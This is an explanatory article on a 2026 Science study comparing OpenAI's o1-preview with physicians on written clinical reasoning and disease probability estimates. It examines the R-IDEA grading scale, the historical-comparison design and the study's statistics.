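# How OpenAI's o1 Wrote Up Clinical Reasoning and Estimated Disease Probabilities in the 2026 Harvard Study in Science

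## What was the study, and which parts of it are at issue here?

On 30 April 2026 the journal *Science* published a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and Stanford University, under the title "Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician". They gave a series of medical tasks to OpenAI's o1 and compared its answers with those of physicians. o1 is a large language model, a computer program that has learned to produce text from a vast body of existing text. Peter Brodeur, a clinical fellow at Beth Israel Deaconess, is the first author, and Arjun Manrai and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School are the senior authors.

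The study is about clinical reasoning, which means gathering information about a patient and using it to decide what is wrong and what to do about it. Researchers had mostly tested language models on medicine with multiple-choice questions. Brodeur and his colleagues thought these tests no longer revealed much, because models already scored so well on them and nobody knew how the scores related to work with real patients. They instead used tasks in which a physician has to write out an answer or give a specific number.

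Two of the study's six experiments are at issue here. In one, physicians graded the reasoning that an early version of o1 wrote out for 20 teaching cases, and gave 78 of its 80 responses a perfect score. In the other, the same version estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test. Its estimates were mostly closer to the published evidence than clinicians' estimates had been, though a few were very far off. Both tasks concern the steps on the way to a diagnosis, so a model could name the right disease and still do badly at either.

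### From "Superhuman performance" to "Performance"

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) posted the study on 14 December 2024 as a preprint, a manuscript released before a journal has accepted it. Its title was *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. That version described five experiments, none of them in an emergency room. The June 2025 version added one, on 79 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. The *Science* article reports 76 patients, and its title no longer includes the word "Superhuman". The article is four pages long (volume 392, pages 524 to 527), according to the reference in EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning*.

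The word "superhuman" in the old title never fit all of the results. In the December 2024 abstract, the authors reported significant improvements in listing possible diagnoses and in the quality of diagnostic and management reasoning, which includes the first task at issue here, writing up clinical reasoning. They reported no improvement in the second task, estimating probabilities, where they judged o1-preview to be similar to past models.

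### Some clinical terms

A vignette is a short written patient case that teachers and examiners use in place of a real patient. One vignette in the probability task describes little more than a 45-year-old woman who comes in for an annual visit and has no symptoms of breast cancer and no specific risk factors for it. Other written cases give the patient's complaint first and the examination and test results later, so that the reader has to reason from incomplete information and then revise.

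A differential diagnosis is the ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Physicians use a list because their first idea is often wrong, and the list can still be useful when it is. Brodeur and colleagues give the example of a published hospital case in which the patient was infected with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*. The model ranked anthrax of the skin first, tularemia (another bacterial infection) second and the correct diagnosis third. The graders gave the list the top score because it contained the exact diagnosis, and the authors count the case among those the model diagnosed correctly. "Correctly diagnosed" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model's first choice was right.

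The physicians in the study are either residents, who have finished medical school and are still in specialist training, or attending physicians, who are fully qualified senior doctors and in teaching hospitals also supervise residents. The difference matters for any claim that a model "beat physicians", because a group of mostly residents sets a different standard from a group of attendings.

### The six experiments

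In the order of the preprint's results, with the two at issue here marked, the experiments were these:

1. The model read 143 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), difficult real cases that the journal publishes in full, and produced a differential diagnosis and a plan for the next tests.
2. The model worked through 20 cases from NEJM Healer, a set of virtual patient encounters made for teaching and assessing clinical reasoning, and physicians graded how well it set out its reasoning in writing (at issue here).
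3. The model answered questions about what to do for the patient in five cases known as the "Grey Matters" cases, on matters that ranged from antibiotics to conversations about the end of life.
4. The model diagnosed six vignettes adapted from a 1994 study of diagnostic computer programs, and gave the findings for and against each of its three leading diagnoses.
5. The model estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one, in four patient vignettes, and also answered a purely statistical question about a hypothetical test (at issue here).
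6. The model gave second opinions on real emergency room patients from the text in their hospital records, at three points between arrival and admission.

The emergency room experiment drew most of the attention, including the headlines in Harvard Magazine (*AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*) and eWeek (*OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*). At triage, when a nurse has just seen the patient and little is known, o1 named the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for two attending physicians. That result is only context here, because it came from a different version of the model and from messy hospital records, while the written-reasoning and probability tasks used tidy cases written for teaching or for a survey. Good performance in the emergency room is not evidence that the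 model's notes are well argued or that its probabilities are right.

### Two versions of o1

OpenAI describes o1 as a reasoning model. Any language model produces its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text so far. An ordinary chat model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first writes out its working, often at length. In this working, which researchers call a chain of thought, the model can split the problem into steps, try an approach, abandon it and correct a mistake. This takes extra time and computing power for every question, which developers hope the improvement in the answers will justify.

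OpenAI (2024) released o1-preview, the first of these models, on 12 September 2024. To show that the approach worked, the company reported results on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where its existing model GPT-4o solved 13% of the problems and the reasoning model solved 83%. It described o1-preview as an early model that could not browse the web or accept files or images from users. In a medical study, the model could therefore only read and write text, and could not look at X-rays or listen to patients.

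The word "reasoning" has two easily confused meanings in this study. A reasoning model is one that produces working before it answers. Clinical reasoning, as the physicians graded it, is the differential diagnosis and the case for it, laid out in the answer so that a colleague could follow. The physicians graded only the finished response, so their scores don't directly measure the working that came before it.

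Both of the tasks at issue here used o1-preview. The emergency room experiment used the later, finished o1, alongside GPT-4o. Accounts of the study often mix up the two versions. Harvard Magazine, for example, attributes the emergency room result to o1-preview, but the preprint's methods section lists o1. The error makes little difference to a general account, but it matters to anyone combining the results to describe one system, because no single version of the model did all six experiments.

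By the time of publication, o1-preview was nineteen months old and OpenAI had replaced it, as the researchers acknowledge. Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, reports that they want trials of newer models, and gives OpenAI's o3 as an example of a successor that reasons better and can handle more than text. "We've largely moved on with our research," Rodman told Narang. The scores therefore record what one model could do in late 2024. Any weakness they show may since have disappeared, but we can't tell from this study.

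### Old answers from physicians, new ones from the model

For both tasks, the authors gave o1-preview questions that an earlier team had already put to physicians, and compared its answers with the physicians' recorded ones. They did not recruit new physicians. Most of the study used this design, which is called a historical comparison. The preprint's abstract gives the primary outcome as a comparison with identical earlier experiments that had human participants. The exception was the emergency room experiment, in which two attending physicians gave fresh opinions on the same patients as the model, and the graders did not know whose opinion they were reading.

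The existing answers for the written reasoning came from a study at two academic medical centers, which Mitchell (2024) describes in *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study*. The researchers recruited 21 attendings and 18 residents, and each worked through one of 20 cases, an average of about two physicians per case. Each case had four stages: the complaint and vital signs, further questions to the patient, the physical examination, and tests and imaging. At each stage, the physicians wrote a differential diagnosis and justified it. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did all 20 cases under the same instructions. Later, o1-preview also did all 20, producing 80 responses, one for each stage of each case.

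The human answers for the probability task come from a survey of primary care practitioners that Morgan, Pineles and colleagues ran between June 2018 and November 2019 and reported in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021). In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023), Rodman, Buckley and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the same questions 100 times. The new study also ran o1-preview 100 times on each case.

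Reusing existing questions is inexpensive and lets readers compare several generations of models on the same set. It also limits how far anyone could have shaped the questions to suit the new model, since they all existed before it did. But it cannot make the circumstances equal for the doctors and the model. A doctor who fills in a paper form at a clinic meeting, with no patient at stake, may not give the same estimate as in a real decision. The variation in the two sets of estimates also has different sources. Answers from several hundred clinicians, each responding once, show how much clinicians disagree with one another, while a hundred runs of one model show only how much its answers vary when someone repeats the question.

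Most of the people compared with o1-preview came from the probability survey. It had 553 respondents, of whom 492 were physicians (290 residents, who were still in training, and 202 attendings) and 61 were nurse practitioners or physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients without being physicians. The management cases add 92 physicians from an earlier randomized trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, and the six diagnostic vignettes add 50 sets of physicians' responses. The written-reasoning result, in which o1-preview earned 78 perfect scores, rests on a comparison with 39 physicians. Any claim that o1-preview outperformed "hundreds of physicians" is therefore mainly about estimating probabilities and does not extend to the quality of its notes.

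Some of the people involved had ties to companies with an interest in the outcome. Eric Horvitz, one of the authors, works for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Raja-Elie Abdulnour, a co-author of the earlier study that supplied the physicians' written reasoning, worked for the Massachusetts Medical Society, which owns NEJM Healer. Mitchell notes that Abdulnour had no equity in the product and took no royalties from it, and that the society did not fund the work. Such ties bear more on the written-reasoning task than on the probability task, because the score for a note's quality depends on the judgment of the physician who reads it, whereas anyone can check whether an estimate of 70% falls within the range that the medical literature supports.

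## How is written clinical reasoning graded?

When physicians admit a patient to hospital, they write a note. Much of it records what the patient told them, what they found on examination and what the tests showed. In the assessment, they say what they think is wrong and why. The next doctor to look after the patient often wasn't there, and has to learn from the assessment what the first doctor considered and on what evidence. Kotwal, Klimpl and colleagues (2019), in *Documentation of Clinical Reasoning in Admission Notes of Hospitalists*, call good documentation of reasoning a professional responsibility and essential for patient safety, but note that there were no accepted standards for grading it.

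Diagnostic errors contribute to 17% of adverse events in hospitals and 10% of patient deaths, according to *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Automated Workplace-Based Assessment* (2023). Two major sources of these errors are premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early) and an incomplete differential diagnosis. Both are easier to catch in writing, because a supervisor can see when a trainee names one disease without giving a reason for rejecting the others, and can ask about it. But trainees seldom get feedback on their notes, partly because supervisors lack the time, and the quality of notes has declined since hospitals adopted electronic records.

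### What a good assessment contains

A good assessment starts with a short summary, which teachers of clinical reasoning call a problem representation. It is usually a single sentence, and writing it takes some interpretation. Deschênes, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Transformation and articulation of clinical data to understand students’ clinical reasoning*, give the example of a 51-year-old woman who has had trouble breathing for the past 24 hours, even at rest. She has to stop for breath when she talks, and a stethoscope picks up a sound like popping bubbles at the base of both lungs. The summary describes her as a middle-aged woman with recent dyspnea (shortness of breath) at rest and bilateral crackles (the popping sounds in both lungs).

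Words such as "acute", "chronic" and "bilateral" are semantic qualifiers, abstract terms that physicians use to distinguish kinds of problems. They are useful because physicians organize their knowledge of diseases in the same terms. The list of causes for acute dyspnea differs from the list for chronic dyspnea, so choosing the right word narrows the possible diagnoses.

After the summary, the writer gives a ranked differential diagnosis, then explains which findings support the leading diagnosis and which count for or against the others. A note can be long and accurate without containing any of this. *Electronic Health Records as an Educational Tool* distinguishes trainees who report from trainees who interpret. A reporter might record that a patient with diabetes has had crushing pain behind the breastbone for an hour, and that it started while the patient was watching television. An interpreter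 also says what could be causing the pain and which cause is most likely.

### An NEJM Healer case

NEJM Healer is an online application in which students practice these steps on virtual patients. A case takes 15 to 30 minutes on average, according to *NEJM Healer*, a guide from Washington State University College of Medicine for its students. The student has to commit to an answer before seeing more of the case.

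Brodeur and his colleagues call the four stages of a case the triage presentation, the review of systems (questions about symptoms), the physical examination and the test results. At every stage the student writes a problem representation and ranks a differential, revising both as information comes in. Lecturio's *A Quick Start Guide to the Healer virtual-patient encounter* shows how a sample summary changes during a case. At triage, the summary describes a 51-year-old man with acute dyspnea at rest and low blood oxygen, but no fever. After the history, it adds that he smokes, has gained weight and has swollen legs. By the end, it also includes signs of excess fluid, extra heart sounds, a normal blood test for heart damage and an enlarged heart on imaging, and the problem looks much more like heart failure than a lung infection.

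The guide tells students to include common diseases, rarer ones and "can't miss" diseases, which threaten life or limb. The last group are the cannot-miss diagnoses in the o1 study, which a physician must consider even when they are unlikely. The application grades the content of a student's differential by comparing it with an expert's at each stage and taking off points for any disease that the expert considered and the student left out. The researchers borrowed the cases but used a different scale for their main result.

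The researchers also left out the part of the exercise that requires deciding what to look for. A student using the application chooses which questions to ask and which parts of the body to examine, and the guide suggests selecting no more than 12 findings per stage. For the study, the researchers divided each case into four sections of text and gave o1-preview the findings to interpret.

The 20 cases covered common complaints such as headache, sore throat, cough, abdominal pain and chest pain, according to MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test*. Brodeur and his colleagues adapted their prompts from an earlier GPT-4 study, *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024), by Stephanie Cabral and colleagues. At each stage of a case, they asked o1-preview for a problem representation, a prioritized differential diagnosis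 and a justification, which produced 80 responses about only 20 patients.

### The R-IDEA scale

The researchers graded the responses with the Revised-IDEA (R-IDEA) score, which comes from *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool* (Schaye, Miller and colleagues, 2022). Schaye and colleagues wanted a better way to give trainees feedback on their admission notes. They started from an older tool, IDEA, named for the four things it scores: interpretive summary, differential diagnosis, explanation of the leading diagnosis, and alternatives. Graders using IDEA marked each of these on a three-point scale but had no description of what each mark meant, so the revised version supplies the descriptions.

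| Domain | What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary (I) | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, the time course, and semantic qualifiers or unifying medical concepts | 4 |
| Differential diagnosis (D) | One point if the list or its ranking is only implied, or if the writer names just a category such as "cardiac"; two if both the diagnoses and their ranking are explicit | 2 |
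| Explanation of lead diagnosis (E) | One point for one objective finding in the explanation; two for two or more | 2 |
| Alternative diagnosis explained (A) | The same, for at least one alternative | 2 |

The summary is worth four points because Schaye and colleagues regard it as a separate skill. They treat the other three domains, worth six points in total, as interrelated parts of two other skills, which are prioritizing and justifying a differential diagnosis.

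Four physicians in New York wrote these descriptions. They scored 90 admission notes in three rounds, comparing their scores after each round and changing the wording where they had disagreed. They then scored 252 more notes, which 13 residents and 17 fellows (doctors training in a subspecialty) had written between 2014 and 2017. The average total was 5.75 out of 10. The trainees did well on the summary, averaging 3.37 out of 4, but badly on explaining an alternative, averaging 0.49 out of 2. Schaye and colleagues think the trainees scored low on alternatives because they spent little time on them, not because of a separate weakness.

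The panel also set a cut-off for high-quality notes, using the Hofstee method. Each physician named the lowest and highest cut-offs and the lowest and highest failure rates they could accept. The team averaged the answers and drew a line from the lowest cut-off, paired with the highest failure rate, to the highest cut-off, paired with the lowest failure rate. They took the score at which this line crossed the actual distribution of scores for the 252 notes. Notes with 6 points or more counted as high quality, and 134 (53%) reached that cut-off.

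A writer can reach the cut-off of 6 with a complete summary and an explicitly ranked list, without giving a reason for any diagnosis. The cut-off also depends on which trainees wrote the notes. With a better group, the same four physicians giving the same answers would have arrived at a higher cut-off.

### How good is the evidence for the scale?

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) describes R-IDEA as a validated scale. Most of the evidence for its validity concerns whether graders agree. Three members of the panel scored the same 50 notes, and their intraclass correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from differences between the notes. The figure for the original IDEA tool had been 0.55.

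The improvement is probably real, but the comparison is weak. The figure of 0.55 comes from only 15 notes and is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.84. The panel members had also spent three rounds settling their differences before they scored the 50 notes. Physicians from outside the panel found the scale easy to use after a 15-minute introduction, but Schaye and colleagues don't report how well those physicians agreed.

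Scores in the four domains also rise and fall together only moderately. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this, was 0.53 for all four domains and 0.69 without the summary. Two writers with the same total may therefore have different strengths. Schaye and colleagues suggest that the summary is harder to grade without clinical knowledge of the case, because the grader has to know which risk factors matter.

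The scale's developers did not test whether high scores correlate with other measures, such as exam results or correct diagnoses, because they had too few trainees. All the trainees were at one institution, and over half of the recorded complaints were shortness of breath or chest pain. In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, clinicians later used two parts of the scale, the differential and the explanation of reasoning, to rate nearly 1,400 resident notes from New York University and the University of Cincinnati.

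### A worked example

Suppose a 62-year-old man comes to hospital with severe chest pain that began two hours ago. He smokes and has high blood pressure. His systolic pressure, the higher number in a reading, is 168 in the right arm and 132 in the left. A chest X-ray shows a widened mediastinum, the space between the lungs. His electrocardiogram (ECG) shows minor changes, and his blood level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, is slightly high. In this invented case, the diagnosis is an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery.

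One doctor writes a thin assessment:

> Man with chest pain, probably cardiac. Repeat troponin and keep on a heart monitor overnight.

Another writes a full one:

> A 62-year-old smoker with high blood pressure has had two hours of acute, severe chest pain. The most likely diagnosis is aortic dissection, because systolic pressure is 36 points lower in the left arm and the mediastinum is wide. A heart attack is less likely. It would fit the troponin and ECG changes but would not explain the difference in pressure between the arms.

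Using the published descriptions, a grader would score them roughly like this:

| Domain | Thin note | Full note |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 1: the complaint only | 4: risk factors, complaint, time course, and "acute" as a qualifier |
| Differential diagnosis | 1: a category, "cardiac" | 2: two named diagnoses, explicitly ranked |
| Explanation of lead diagnosis | 0: no findings | 2: the blood pressure difference and the X-ray |
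| Alternative explained | 0: no alternative | 2: the troponin and the ECG |
| **Total** | **2** | **10** |

The second doctor has to connect the findings to the diagnoses to get all 10 points. If the note listed the same four findings at the end without linking them to a diagnosis, the grader could count them toward the leading diagnosis or the alternative, but not both, and the total would fall to 8.

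Now suppose the second doctor gets it wrong and ranks a heart attack as most likely, because of the troponin and the ECG, and dissection as less likely, despite the X-ray and the difference between the arms. The note still scores 10, because the summary is just as complete, the list is explicitly ranked, and each diagnosis has two findings attached. The mistake could kill the patient, since doctors often treat heart attacks with blood thinners, which are dangerous in a dissection.

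A third doctor might write the same summary, name aortic dissection, support it with the same two findings and stop there. The diagnosis is correct, but the assessment scores 6 because it includes no differential and no alternative. That is reasonable for a teaching tool, because a trainee who considers only one diagnosis will eventually pick the wrong one. But it means a correct assessment can score four points less than an incorrect one.

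False statements lower the score slightly or not at all. If the full note mentioned a new heart murmur that nobody heard in place of the X-ray, a grader who didn't check it against the case would count it as a finding and give 10. A grader who did check could refuse to count it, which would bring the explanation down to one point and the total to 9. If the doctor added the murmur but kept both genuine findings, the score would be 10 either way, because the scale has no deduction for errors.

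Schaye and colleagues deliberately graded whether a note demonstrated reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate, because the panel in New York did not have the patients' full records. They expected a supervisor who used the scale in practice to judge both. Cabral and her colleagues judged both in the earlier study, scoring diagnostic accuracy and incorrect reasoning separately. GPT-4 had the highest R-IDEA scores in that study, but Mitchell reports that it also had significantly more instances of incorrect reasoning than the residents.

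### How physicians graded o1-preview

Two attending physicians in internal medicine, Evelyn Bin Ling of Stanford and Priyank Jain of Cambridge Health Alliance, each scored all 80 of o1-preview's responses. Peter Brodeur, the first author, settled any differences. The researchers also counted how many cannot-miss diagnoses the model included at triage, using lists from the earlier study. This count tests part of a response's content, which R-IDEA does not.

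Ling and Jain gave the same score to 79 of the 80 responses, leaving Brodeur one disagreement to settle. The two graders' weighted kappa was 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond what two graders would reach by chance, with 1 as the maximum, and the weighting counts large disagreements more than small ones. The figure is high, but nearly every response got full marks, so it depends on the very few that did not. It therefore provides little evidence about whether the two graders would also have agreed on mediocre notes.

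The responses differed from the notes for which the New York panel designed the scale. A physician writes an admission note after examining the patient and seeing at least some test results, whereas responses at triage were based only on the complaint and vital signs. Full marks were still possible, because two findings are enough to explain a diagnosis. The researchers had also asked o1-preview for a summary, a ranked list and a justification, all of which R-IDEA measures. The New York trainees were writing ordinary notes, so their average of 5.75 is not a fair standard for the model. The physicians in Cabral's study are a better comparison, because they were also told to write out and justify a differential.

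Brodeur and colleagues deposited the rubrics and their analysis code at Zenodo, a public repository. To repeat the grading, other researchers would also have to ask NEJM Group for the cases.

Ling and Jain, both authors of the study, scored only o1-preview's responses. The scores for GPT-4 and the physicians came from the 2024 study, and neither of them was among its authors. If Ling and Jain were more lenient than the earlier graders, o1-preview would have gained an advantage unrelated to its writing. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* describes steps to hide whether a person or a model had written an answer, but only for the emergency room experiment.

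## How did o1-preview's written reasoning compare with physicians'?

o1-preview earned the full 10 points on 78 of its 80 responses, which is 97.5%, or 98% rounded. On the same 20 cases, GPT-4 had earned full marks on 47 of 80 responses (59%), attending physicians on 28 of 80 (35%) and residents on 16 of 72 (22%). Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with each of the other groups and found a significant difference every time, with a P value below 0.0001. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing but chance separated the groups.

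The residents' total is smaller, at 72, because 18 of them wrote four responses each. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the June 2025 preprint, gives their result as 16 of 80. The 80 looks like a mistake, since the preprint also reports 312 scores across the four groups, which is only possible if the residents have 72. The attendings' total of 80 is harder to explain, because 21 attendings would have written 84 responses. Twenty attendings, one per case, would have written 80, so the researchers may have left one person out, but neither version of the paper explains the difference.

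All of these figures are shares of responses with full marks, not rates of correct diagnosis, so the 98% does not mean that o1-preview diagnosed 98% of the patients correctly. In the 2024 study that supplied the comparison, GPT-4 had a median R-IDEA score of 10. Yet it suggested the correct diagnosis about 40% of the time and had it somewhere in its initial list 67% of the time, according to an interview with Daniel Restrepo, a co-author of that study, in Mass General Brigham's *Research Spotlight*. The physicians' diagnoses were about as accurate as GPT-4's. Brodeur and colleagues did not report how often o1-preview reached the right diagnosis in these 20 cases.

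### The physicians' scores

Cabral and her colleagues randomly assigned each physician one of the 20 cases, according to Healio's *Q&A* (2024). They gave GPT-4 the cases in August 2023. The table combines their results with the newer o1-preview results.

| Group | Full marks | Median score (middle half of scores) | Estimated chance of scoring 8 or more | Responses with incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
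| o1-preview | 78 of 80 (97.5%) | 10 (10–10) | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 47 of 80 (59%) | 10 (9–10) | 99% | 13.8% |
| Attendings | 28 of 80 (35%) | 9 (6–10) | 76% | 12.5% |
| Residents | 16 of 72 (22%) | 8 (4–9) | 56% | 2.8% |

The physicians look much better in the median column than in the first one. The median response from an attending lost only one point. But the attendings' scores varied, with a quarter of their responses scoring 6 or lower, and the residents' scores varied even more.

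The 2024 study counted any score from 8 to 10 as high and estimated each group's chance of reaching that level. The estimates for the physicians are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 51% to 100% for attendings and 23% to 90% for residents. The groups were so small that one or two weak writers could change the result a lot. That may be why the scores of attendings and residents did not differ significantly, as HealthDay's *ChatGPT Capable of Clinical Reasoning* (2024) notes, even though attendings have years more experience.

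Brodeur and colleagues raised the threshold to 10, the full score. They give no reason, but GPT-4 had already reached 99% on the older measure, so o1-preview could hardly have done better. Counting only full scores separates the two models, but it also makes the physicians look worse than the older measure did, because a response that scores 9 counts the same as one that scores 2.

### Wrong statements

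GPT-4 scored high in 2024, but graders found incorrect reasoning in 13.8% of its responses, compared with 12.5% for attendings and 2.8% for residents. Those percentages work out to 11, 10 and 2 responses, respectively. The difference between GPT-4 and the residents was statistically significant, but the difference between GPT-4 and the attendings was not. MDedge writes in its summary line that the AI made more of these errors than "the doctors", which is misleading because GPT-4 made about as many as the attendings.

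The residents, the least experienced group, may have made the fewest errors because they wrote less. The graders counted the responses that contained an error, regardless of length, so longer responses had more chances to include one. Restrepo told Mass General Brigham that GPT-4 wrote more than the physicians did and that the scoring favored long answers. If so, length could have raised both GPT-4's scores and its error count.

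Rodman, a senior author of both studies, told Healio that all of the errors were minor, some so minor that listing them might seem like nitpicking. He complained instead that GPT-4's answers tended to be unfocused and sometimes too general, although it nearly always picked out the relevant findings.

The study can't show whether o1-preview made fewer errors. The preprint's methods section lists only two outcomes for these cases, the R-IDEA score and the share of cannot-miss diagnoses, and the *Science* article reports no others. GPT-4 had clearly beaten physicians on the first but not on the second. It had done worse than residents on errors, and Brodeur and colleagues did not repeat that measure. Ling and Jain were already reading all 80 responses, and counting errors would have shown whether o1-preview had fixed this known fault of GPT-4. The R-IDEA score can't replace that count because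 it doesn't deduct points for false statements.

### Do the graders agree, and with whom?

Ling and Jain's agreement on 79 of the 80 responses is less impressive than it sounds. If each of them had given full marks to 78 responses picked at random, they would still have agreed about 95% of the time. Kappa takes out this chance agreement. In its simplest form it is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

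so a kappa of 0 means that graders agreed no more often than chance would predict.

Correcting for chance agreement matters when nearly all the scores are the same. In another part of the *Science* article, two physicians scored the tests that o1-preview proposed for the NEJM case conferences. They agreed on 87% of them, but kappa was only 0.26 because nearly all the plans fell into one category. Kappa for the written reasoning was 0.89, so Ling and Jain must have mostly picked out the same few responses as falling short, which would rarely happen if they had marked at random.

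Ling and Jain never scored the older answers, and kappa does not measure whether they were as strict as the 2024 graders. In 2024, one team graded both the physicians and GPT-4, and according to Mass General Brigham, the graders did not know whether a doctor or GPT-4 had written each answer. In this respect, GPT-4's lead over the physicians is better established than o1-preview's.

allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique that also appeared as an online letter at *Science*, raises the same problem for five of the six experiments. The letter points out that graders can drift apart in their standards, that the earlier studies may have recruited unusual physicians, and that results from different years are hard to compare. It also objects that the physicians had worked on different cases. That last objection is wrong for this experiment,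 in which o1-preview received the same 20 cases as the physicians.

The medians in the table give some idea of how much a difference in grading could matter. If Ling and Jain were one point more generous than the earlier graders on every response, then by their standard at least three quarters of GPT-4's responses and at least half of the attendings' would have earned full marks, because those responses had already scored 9 or 10. o1-preview's lead over GPT-4 would shrink from almost 40 percentage points to less than 25, and its lead over attendings from more than 60 to less than 50. It would still be well ahead of the attendings, since a quarter of their responses had scored 6 or lower and would rise to 7 at most. Its lead over GPT-4 depends more on the grading, because so many of GPT-4's imperfect responses had missed full marks by one point.

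### How the researchers tested the difference

Brodeur and colleagues calculated their P values with McNemar's test, which is meant for paired yes-or-no results. The yes-or-no result was whether a response earned full marks. Each pair consisted of two responses to the same stage of the same case, such as o1-preview's and an attending's answers after the physical examination.

The test uses only pairs in which one response earned full marks and the other did not, which *TRIAGE*, a paper on assessing medical AI models, calls discordant pairs. It leaves out the rest because they favor neither side. If the two sides were equally good, each should do better in about half of the discordant pairs.

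The published totals allow only a few possible splits. o1-preview had 50 more perfect responses than the attendings and fell short only twice, so the attendings can have come out ahead in at most two pairs. The split was therefore 50 to 0, 51 to 1 or 52 to 2, which would essentially never happen if each side were equally likely to come out ahead. Against GPT-4, the split was between 31 to 0 and 33 to 2. Even 33 to 2 would come up by chance only about once in 27 million tries.

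Those odds, however, assume 80 separate tosses.

### Eighty responses, twenty cases

The four stages of a case describe the same patient with the same illness, so a case that is easy to write about at the second stage will probably be easy at the third. The physicians' responses are also related because the same physician wrote all four for a case. An attending who doesn't explain the alternative diagnosis at triage will quite likely not explain it after the blood tests either, so one habit can produce four imperfect scores.

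If every physician scored either 10 at all four stages or less than 10 at all four, each physician's last three responses would add no information, and a sample of 80 would effectively be a sample of 20. The responses are presumably only partly correlated, but McNemar's test treats each pair as independent of the rest, so it makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Other researchers have run into this problem. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* compared patients' answers with those of family members, and each patient and relative answered several questions. The ordinary test would have underestimated the uncertainty, so the researchers used an adjusted version by Durkalski and colleagues. It first works out one number for each cluster, which here would be a case: the number of pairs that o1-preview won, minus the number it lost, divided by the number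 of pairs. It then checks whether these numbers lean consistently in one direction:

χ² = (sum of the case differences)² / (sum of the squared case differences)

With 20 cases, this can never exceed 20, however many responses each case contains.

Brodeur and colleagues don't report a test of this kind, but the totals are enough to calculate the worst outcome for o1-preview, in which its wins are concentrated in as few cases as possible. Against attendings, χ² would then be about 11.8 (P ≈ 0.0006), and against GPT-4 it would be about 7.2 (P ≈ 0.007). Both P values are below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. So o1-preview's higher scores are very unlikely to be due to chance in which cases the researchers used, although the evidence is weaker than "P < 0.0001" suggests, particularly for the comparison with GPT-4. This kind of adjustment can't correct for a difference between the two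 sets of graders.

The small number of cases also limits how far the result generalizes. Judging by the total of 80, only one attending answered each case, so a low score could reflect either a hard case or a physician who writes brief notes, and readers can't tell which from the data. Rodman told Healio that the cases include red herrings and irrelevant details, as real practice does, but that their authors had carefully prepared them for teaching.

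### Dangerous diagnoses at triage

The second outcome was the share of cannot-miss diagnoses that o1-preview named at triage. The reference lists came from the 2024 study, and three attending physicians had verified them. Naming three of a case's four cannot-miss diagnoses, for example, would score 0.75. Two of the 20 cases had no cannot-miss diagnoses on the earlier list, which left 18.

The median share of dangerous diagnoses on the list that o1-preview named was 0.92 (interquartile range 0.62 to 1.0). It named all of them in at least a quarter of the cases and left out more than a third of them in about a quarter. A physician might well add a missing diagnosis later, once the examination or a test suggested it. The researchers made this count only at triage, so it doesn't show whether o1-preview did the same.

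o1-preview's share was not significantly higher than that of GPT-4, the attendings or the residents. The researchers compared the groups two at a time with t-tests, which check whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. Because every extra test is another opportunity for a false alarm, they also applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction. Comparing four groups in pairs takes six tests, and under this correction the smallest of six P values has to be below 0.05 divided by six, or about 0.008, before it counts as significant. The next smallest has to be below 0.05 divided by five, and so on.

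With 18 cases and such a strict correction, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement by o1-preview over the others. But GPT-4 had not done significantly better than the physicians in 2024 either, so neither model has a demonstrated advantage on the only measure in this experiment that depends on which diseases the writer names. A mistake here can also matter more than a lost point on R-IDEA, because clinicians who don't think of a torn aorta at triage won't order the scan that would find it.

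In the *Science* article, the authors list the "crucial cannot-miss diagnoses" among their limitations, as an example of a task on which they did not find a robust improvement over earlier models. The June 2025 preprint reported the same numbers but did not include them among its limitations, and its discussion described "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". The published abstract is more restrained but still says that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments. In the NEJM Healer cases, the model outperformed them only on R-IDEA scores.

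## Does a perfect score show good reasoning?

There is a good case that it does. Physicians created R-IDEA to grade other physicians and published it two years before OpenAI released o1-preview, so they can't have designed it to suit the model. Ling and Jain scored the 80 responses separately and disagreed about only one. On the same 20 cases, o1-preview earned full marks far more often than GPT-4, which had outscored the physicians. The scale gives points for named diseases and specific findings, so fluent filler would not have been enough. The model also had to produce its own answers, without the options a multiple-choice exam would provide.

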